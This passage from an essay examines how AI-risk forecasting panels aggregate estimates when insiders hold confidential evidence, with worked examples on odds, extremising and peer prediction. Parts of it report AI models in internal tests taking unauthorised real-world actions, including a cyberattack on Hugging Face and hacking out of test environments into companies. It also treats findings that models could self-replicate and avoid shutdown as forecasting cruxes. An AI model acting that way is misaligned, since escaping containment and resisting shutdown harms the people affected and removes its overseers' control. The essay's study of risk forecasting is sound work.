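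After this disclosure, the existence of Model 2 was shared information, and any panellist could take into account that Anthropic had a stronger model than the public could use. Most other information about the model remained unshared, because outsiders had only the company's description, while employees could draw on their own experience of working with it.

Insiders may have information that suggests greater risk. Fortune (2026), in an article on a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, quoted the remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff probably see more confidential results than junior staff. However, they may also have joined because they were already worried, and the remark is only one person's impression.

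An employee who takes part in a survey can raise their forecast because of confidential information without giving the reason, and the information then affects one forecast among many. In a debate, others will ask for the reason, and the employee may have to offer an argument from public information that did not determine the number. The employee will then seem to be drawing an unusually alarming conclusion from familiar evidence, so the others can mistake a difference in information for a difference in judgment. If any of the concerned participants in the debate study had confidential knowledge, the sceptics could have understood every argument those participants made without learning why their forecasts were so high.

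Anonymous rounds don't solve this problem. They hide who wrote an explanation, but a detailed fact about an unreleased model reveals which company it came from, and sharing it may break a confidentiality agreement even if the writer stays anonymous.

Companies may also each hold part of the relevant evidence. Fortune reports that models in internal tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Suppose an employee of each company had joined a panel before the incidents became public, knowing only about their own company's. Each might reasonably have blamed a badly designed test, while someone who knew about both incidents would have had more reason to suspect a general problem. As with the river and the dam in the evacuation task, neither employee could have known how much the two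 facts mattered together.

Outside evaluators can turn some of this knowledge into shared information, but only if the company gives them access and allows them to publish what they find. When evaluators can publish only a general conclusion, panellists learn what the evaluators think without being able to check why. The conclusion is still useful, but panellists who all rely on it have only one source between them.

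### Different evidence or different interpretations

Exchanging information can resolve a disagreement if people know different things, but it may not help if they interpret the same information differently. Rosenberg and colleagues found a good deal of disagreement over interpretation. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Both observations are public, but the groups differed over which was the better guide to AI.

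They also disagreed about how far to trust theoretical arguments. The concerned group was more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Fortune's article mentions models from several developers that hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies. This is much closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023.

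The groups agreed about more than their headline figures suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Their forecasts for a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% and 40% respectively. But they differed widely on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. No panel member has a fact about the 22nd century that would settle this disagreement, so better pooling of what members know probably wouldn't settle it either.

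Definitions explain another part of the gap. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, separates disagreements over definitions from those over facts, causes and moral values. In the debate study, when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. Some of the sceptics' doubt was therefore about whether a disaster would kill everyone, but most of the gap remained.

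The same issue arises in LEAP. The median expert expects AI to account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century if progress is rapid. Members who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming entangled with every other danger, while those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Two members could therefore expect the same nuclear war but disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

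LEAP members also used the same fact to support opposite forecasts. They estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. Members who expected an early restriction took this as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act, while those who expected a later one argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

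Members can also move in different directions over time. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale up to 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimates by more than one point and 11% lowered them by more than one. Some of the changes may be noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but the same nine months of AI news clearly didn't move everyone's estimates in the same direction.

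Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters in the tournament may have failed to agree because people who don't expect to be proved wrong soon look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, but this could have a simpler cause. People who talk mostly to worried colleagues may assume that everyone has heard the same arguments and found them equally convincing.

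### Measuring what would change a forecast

The debate study also measured how much particular pieces of evidence would matter to each participant. Participants looked for "cruxes", events that might happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts of catastrophe. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael gave these forecasts:

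| | Chance of this conclusion by the end of 2030 | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | Catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The difference between the last two columns is a kind of cue weight. The evaluators' conclusion would add 11.1 percentage points to Yael's forecast and 0.024 points to Blake's. Blake's shift was unusually small. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that the evaluators would reach that conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning whether they did would typically remove about 5% of the disagreement between a sceptical and a concerned participant.

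Learning the answer to another question would probably have pushed the groups further apart. The question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. A concerned participant, alias Riley, would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if they did and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would keep their forecasts the same either way. One said these researchers seemed to think so differently that a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. So the groups disagree about whose opinions count as evidence, as well as what the evidence means.

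These weights may be inaccurate, because participants reported them for events that had not happened, and people often misjudge what influences them, as the family doctors in Harries's study did. The researchers calculated the forecasts in the last column from participants' other answers, so a careless answer to one question distorts the result for another.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the study's published data, contains each participant's conditional forecasts, which show how learning of a future discovery would affect that person's estimate. To detect the common knowledge effect, a researcher would also need to know which evidence each member already had. A tournament could collect this with little effort by asking every participant, before any discussion, to list the evidence behind their estimate.

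## What the effect implies for a single probability of AI catastrophe

When a panel publishes the median or mean of its members' estimates, evidence that only one or two members have can barely move the published figure. The estate agents' example was easy to work out because dollar amounts can be added. With probabilities, the calculation has to use odds, because a fact that raises one person's estimate from 5% to 17% can't raise someone else's from 95% to 107%.

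Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose an AI company runs a confidential safety test, and an alarming result would turn up in 80% of the futures that end in catastrophe and 20% of those that don't. An alarming result is then four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts at 5% and sees an alarming result moves to odds of 4 to 19, or 17.4%. A reassuring result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 1/4, and would move the same person to odds of 1 to 76, or 1.3%.

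Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on this scale independent pieces of evidence add up as the defects in the house did:

Log-odds given all the evidence = log-odds given the shared evidence + log(first likelihood ratio) + log(second likelihood ratio) + ...

### Ten members and two private results

In a hypothetical panel, ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The evidence they all share supports 5%. Two members work for different companies, and each has seen an alarming result, with a likelihood ratio of 4, from a separate test. Those two say 17.4% and the other eight say 5%.

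The median is 5%, the same as if nobody had run either test. The mean is 7.5%. The geometric mean of the odds, found by averaging the log-odds and converting back, gives 6.5%. But someone who had seen both results would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4 twice, get 16 to 19, and estimate 46%.

The problem is clearest with the geometric mean. Each result adds log 4 to one member's log-odds and nothing to the other nine's, so it adds only a tenth of log 4 to the average. The n/N rule applies to log-odds here as it did to dollars. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, therefore asks why anyone would average the experts' evidence when adding it would count all of it.

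Adding is right only if the two results are independent. If both members had seen the same test, the full-information estimate would be 17.4%, but the ten estimates and every average of them would be unchanged.

### Whether the figure is too high or too low

The private results could have been reassuring instead, so we can't conclude from the 46% alone that published figures understate the risk. The table shows what happens in each case, and how often each would arise if the shared estimate of 5% is sound and both tests work as described.

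| Private results | How often | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Full-information estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarming | 7% | 5% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 46% |
| One of each | 32% | 5% | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5% |
| Both reassuring | 61% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% |

When the two results agree, every average lies between the 5% that the shared evidence supports and the full-information estimate. The common knowledge effect therefore pulls the figure towards the shared evidence, which makes it too low when the private evidence is alarming and too high when it is reassuring. (In the middle row the mean is slightly too high for a different reason: one alarming result raises a 5% estimate by 12 percentage points, while one reassuring result can lower it by less than 4.)

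Over many such panels, the mean would be right on average, because a few large underestimates balance many small overestimates. So an outsider who knows that some members hold confidential evidence has no reason to adjust the published figure up or down. But the underestimates matter more, because a government that prepares for a 7.5% risk when the evidence supports 46% may do far too little, while one that prepares for 4.3% when the evidence supports 0.3% wastes some effort.

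It is hard to guess which case real panels are in. An employee may know about an incident their company has not reported, or a successful safety method it has not published. The shared evidence can also be wrong, and then pooling the private results would still start from a wrong estimate.

A reader who knew that the shared evidence supported 5% could at least infer from a mean of 7.5% that the private evidence was alarming on balance. Without that starting point, even the full list of ten estimates doesn't reveal the direction of the error. Eight estimates of 5% and two of 17.4% could come from any of these panels:

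| What the members know | Full-information estimate |
|---|---|
| Shared evidence supports 5%, and two members hold independent alarming results | 46% |
| Shared evidence supports 5%, and two members hold the same alarming result | 17.4% |
| Shared evidence supports 17.4%, and eight members hold the same reassuring result | 5% |
| Shared evidence supports 17.4%, and eight members hold independent reassuring results | 0.0003% |

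The mean is 7.5% in every row. It is too low in the first two and too high in the last two.

### Pushing the figure away from its starting point

Forecasters often correct an average by extremising it, which means moving it further from where the members started. This can fully correct the average for the first panel in that list. The private results moved the average log-odds by a tenth of what they should have, so multiplying the move by ten turns 6.5% into 46%. If the two members had seen the same test, the right multiple would be five. Neyman reports that a multiple of two has done well on real forecasts, but here it would give 8.4%.

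The correction requires knowing the starting point, and a small mistake about it can greatly change the result. The table shows the corrected figure for the same geometric mean of 6.5%.

| Assumed starting point | Move multiplied by 2 | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13.5% | 64% | 99% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 17.4% | 46% |
| 8% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Many people would reasonably call 3% and 8% similar views of AI risk, but with the largest multiple, choosing between them determines whether the panel reports near-certain catastrophe or a risk below 1%. Doubling the move from 50% would be no safer, since it would give 0.5%. A correction can also make the average less extreme. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, which measures from the base rate, did so in 18% to 73% of cases on several public data sets.

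Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculated how much knowing the experts' starting estimate helps in the worst case. They considered experts estimating a number, such as economic growth, when each piece of information adds less the more one already has. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement over the starting estimate that it achieves. With five experts, a plain average always achieves at least 34%, and no method that uses only the five estimates can guarantee more than 36%. Moving the average further from a known starting estimate guarantees 41%. They also proved that multiplying the average's distance from the starting estimate by a fixed amount can't do well both when the experts' evidence is identical and when it is independent.

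The degree of overlap is hard to judge. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which two forecasters both start at 50% and both end up at two-thirds. The best combined figure rises from two-thirds to four-fifths as the overlap in their information falls. Neyman gives a case where the combined figure is below four-fifths even though the evidence is separate. A coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and two people forecast tomorrow's toss after each sees a different practice toss land heads. Each says two-thirds, but the right combined figure is three-quarters, because the practice tosses bear on tomorrow's toss only through what they reveal about the coin.

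Evidence about AI may often work like those tosses. Suppose that catastrophe is possible only if advanced AI turns out to be hard to control. On the shared evidence, there is a 20% chance that control is hard and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it is, so the overall chance of catastrophe is again 5%. Both confidential tests show only whether control is hard. A member who says 17.4% must be about 70% sure that it is, and someone who had seen both results would be about 95% sure. The full-information estimate is then 24% rather than 46%, and more tests of this kind could never raise it above 25%. To combine the evidence properly, the panel has to know which step of the argument each result supports.

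### Asking members to predict one another

Peer predictions could supply some of the missing information without anyone having to wait for the outcome. Rilling designed the neutral pivot for one-off forecasts like this one. If all ten members of the first panel expected the others to say 5%, the minimal pivot would raise the mean from 7.5% to 10%, and the neutral pivot would raise it to 12%. Both would move the mean in the right direction but leave it far below 46%.

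In principle, peer predictions could also reveal overlap. Two members who knew that they had seen the same test would each expect the other nine to average 6.4% instead of 5%. But such a small difference would be hard to detect in a rough guess, and a coordinator could simply ask members which tests they had seen. The panel would also have to collect peer predictions before it circulated any estimates, because afterwards everybody could calculate the average.

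A more serious problem is that a difference of opinion can produce the same estimates and predictions as private evidence. Suppose the two members at 17.4% have seen no confidential results. They have read the same material as their colleagues but trust theoretical arguments more, and they know that they do. They will still say 17.4% and expect the others to say 5%. Pivoting would raise the group's figure just as much, even though no member has evidence that the others lack.

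A payment for correctly predicting a global catastrophe can't motivate members, because money would be worthless after one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a similar case in which employees estimate the risk that their firm will go bankrupt. If the firm can pay them only when it survives, they do best by saying the risk is zero.

The organisers could reward members for matching one another instead, but that discourages them from using what only they know. In an example from the same review, a game pays two people for labelling a picture identically. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Likewise, if the panel paid its members for being close to the median, both insiders would do best by saying 5%, and their evidence would no longer affect the mean either.

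Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a more careful version that randomly divides highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and has each team predict the other's median. They hope to design the rules so that a careful best guess at the true answer is also the best prediction of the other team's median. They treat success at this as an imperfect substitute for accuracy, which should earn trust, for example by predicting events that people can check.

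In an experiment with 1,284 people, described in the review on mechanisms, this kind of reward produced forecasts almost as accurate as those produced by paying for correct answers. But those participants were predicting the views of superforecasters, who probably knew more than they did. An insider on an AI-risk panel would be predicting the views of people who lack the insider's evidence.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to remove that disadvantage. Participants forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast. Most participants are paid according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast as a stand-in for the truth, and the last few get a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen all the others' forecasts,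 so an insider's evidence can still influence the forecast that determines the insider's reward. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a stable strategy if participants start from the same beliefs and their evidence is independent once the outcome is known, but panels on AI risk probably fail both conditions.

### How these panels differ from laboratory groups

Nobody can measure a panel's cue weights from a single estimate, the way Gigone and Hastie measured their groups' weights from many. The arithmetic of averaging still applies to any panel that publishes a mean or median. It is unknown whether discussion strengthens or weakens the effect in these panels.

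The ten-member example also assumed that everyone would agree on what a test result means, but real panellists disagree. In the debate study, participants' conditional forecasts show the likelihood ratio each gave to a finding by evaluators that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being switched off. The ratio was about 1.5 for Yael, who was concerned, and 1.1 for Blake, a sceptic, although Yael's forecast would move hundreds of times further in percentage points. The median sceptic's ratio was about 10, so the typical sceptic would treat this finding as much stronger evidence than Yael would.

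According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the questions that mattered most to the two sides also differed: the concerned group's tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The institute concluded that investigating one group's uncertainties would often fail to persuade the other.

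Some of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that participants in its 2022 tournament who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological and nuclear weapons. Few people can have had private evidence about all three, so a general outlook, such as how fragile someone thinks civilisation is, explains the pattern more easily.

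If members interpret evidence differently, there may be no single full-information estimate. Suppose both insiders disclose their results and everyone believes them, but half of the panel thinks laboratory tests provide no evidence about catastrophe. That half will say 5% and the other half 46%. Nobody is missing any evidence, so correcting for unshared information would be a mistake.

The experiments also gave people cues as separate items, but an employee who has worked with an unreleased model for a year may have a general sense, built up from hundreds of small episodes, that it is hard to supervise. It is unclear whether the panel should count that as one piece of evidence or many, and how much a similar impression from a colleague on the same team would add. The employee can report a likelihood ratio, but it will be a rough judgment, and nobody else can check it as they could check whether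 a student skipped lectures.

Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that averaging probabilities can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of finding what the evidence supports. If a panel publishes a mean that gives ten experts equal weight, that mean is a fair summary of what the experts think. Readers are wrong to treat it as the estimate that the experts' combined evidence would justify.

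### What a panel could publish with its number

A panel could tell its readers much more with little extra work. Karger and colleagues observe that probabilities alone persuade few people, and that people want explanations of what the numbers mean. For unshared evidence, the most useful explanation is a list of what only a few members knew. To make this list, each member would write down an estimate before any discussion, along with the main evidence behind it and which of that evidence the others probably lack. Each would also write down what they would estimate from the shared evidence alone, so that readers can see the starting point, which is not visible in the averages.

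For each item that few members held, the panel could then publish how many held it, whether they got it from the same source, and how much it changed their estimates. Members with confidential evidence could give its likelihood ratio without describing it, and privately tell the coordinator where it came from so that the panel doesn't count the same evidence twice. This is much weaker than full disclosure, since the others have to take the ratio on trust, but it would help the panel distinguish an insider with unusual information from a colleague who is simply more pessimistic. Some details, such as how AI might help someone make a biological weapon, should stay private even when no contract requires it.

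Publishing estimates from before and after disclosure would show how much the new evidence changed them. For example, after the two insiders describe their independent results, the listeners might be a little wary and treat each result as having a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The eight other members | 5% | 17.4% |
| The two insiders | 17.4% | 29.6% |
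| Median | 5% | 17.4% |
| Mean | 7.5% | 19.8% |

A reader of this table would see that the median more than tripled once the results came out, so the first figure had left out something important, and that the insiders are still well above the rest. Here the gap remains because each member discounts what they haven't seen for themselves. In another panel, it might reflect a dispute about theory, and the written explanations should help readers tell which. The earlier estimates are worth keeping because members who have heard one another's views may simply have moved closer together, as Ruth's group could in Delphi rounds without anyone mentioning the lectures.

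The panel should also publish all the individual estimates, without names if necessary. A median of 5% could come from ten people who all say 5%, or from a panel in which four people say 40%. The choice of average can also matter a lot when somebody is extremely confident. If one of the eight members at 5% had said 0.0001%, the median would still be 5% and the mean would fall only from 7.5% to 7.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds would drop from 6.5% to 2.3%. With the full list, readers can see that one person caused the drop and look up what that person claimed to know.
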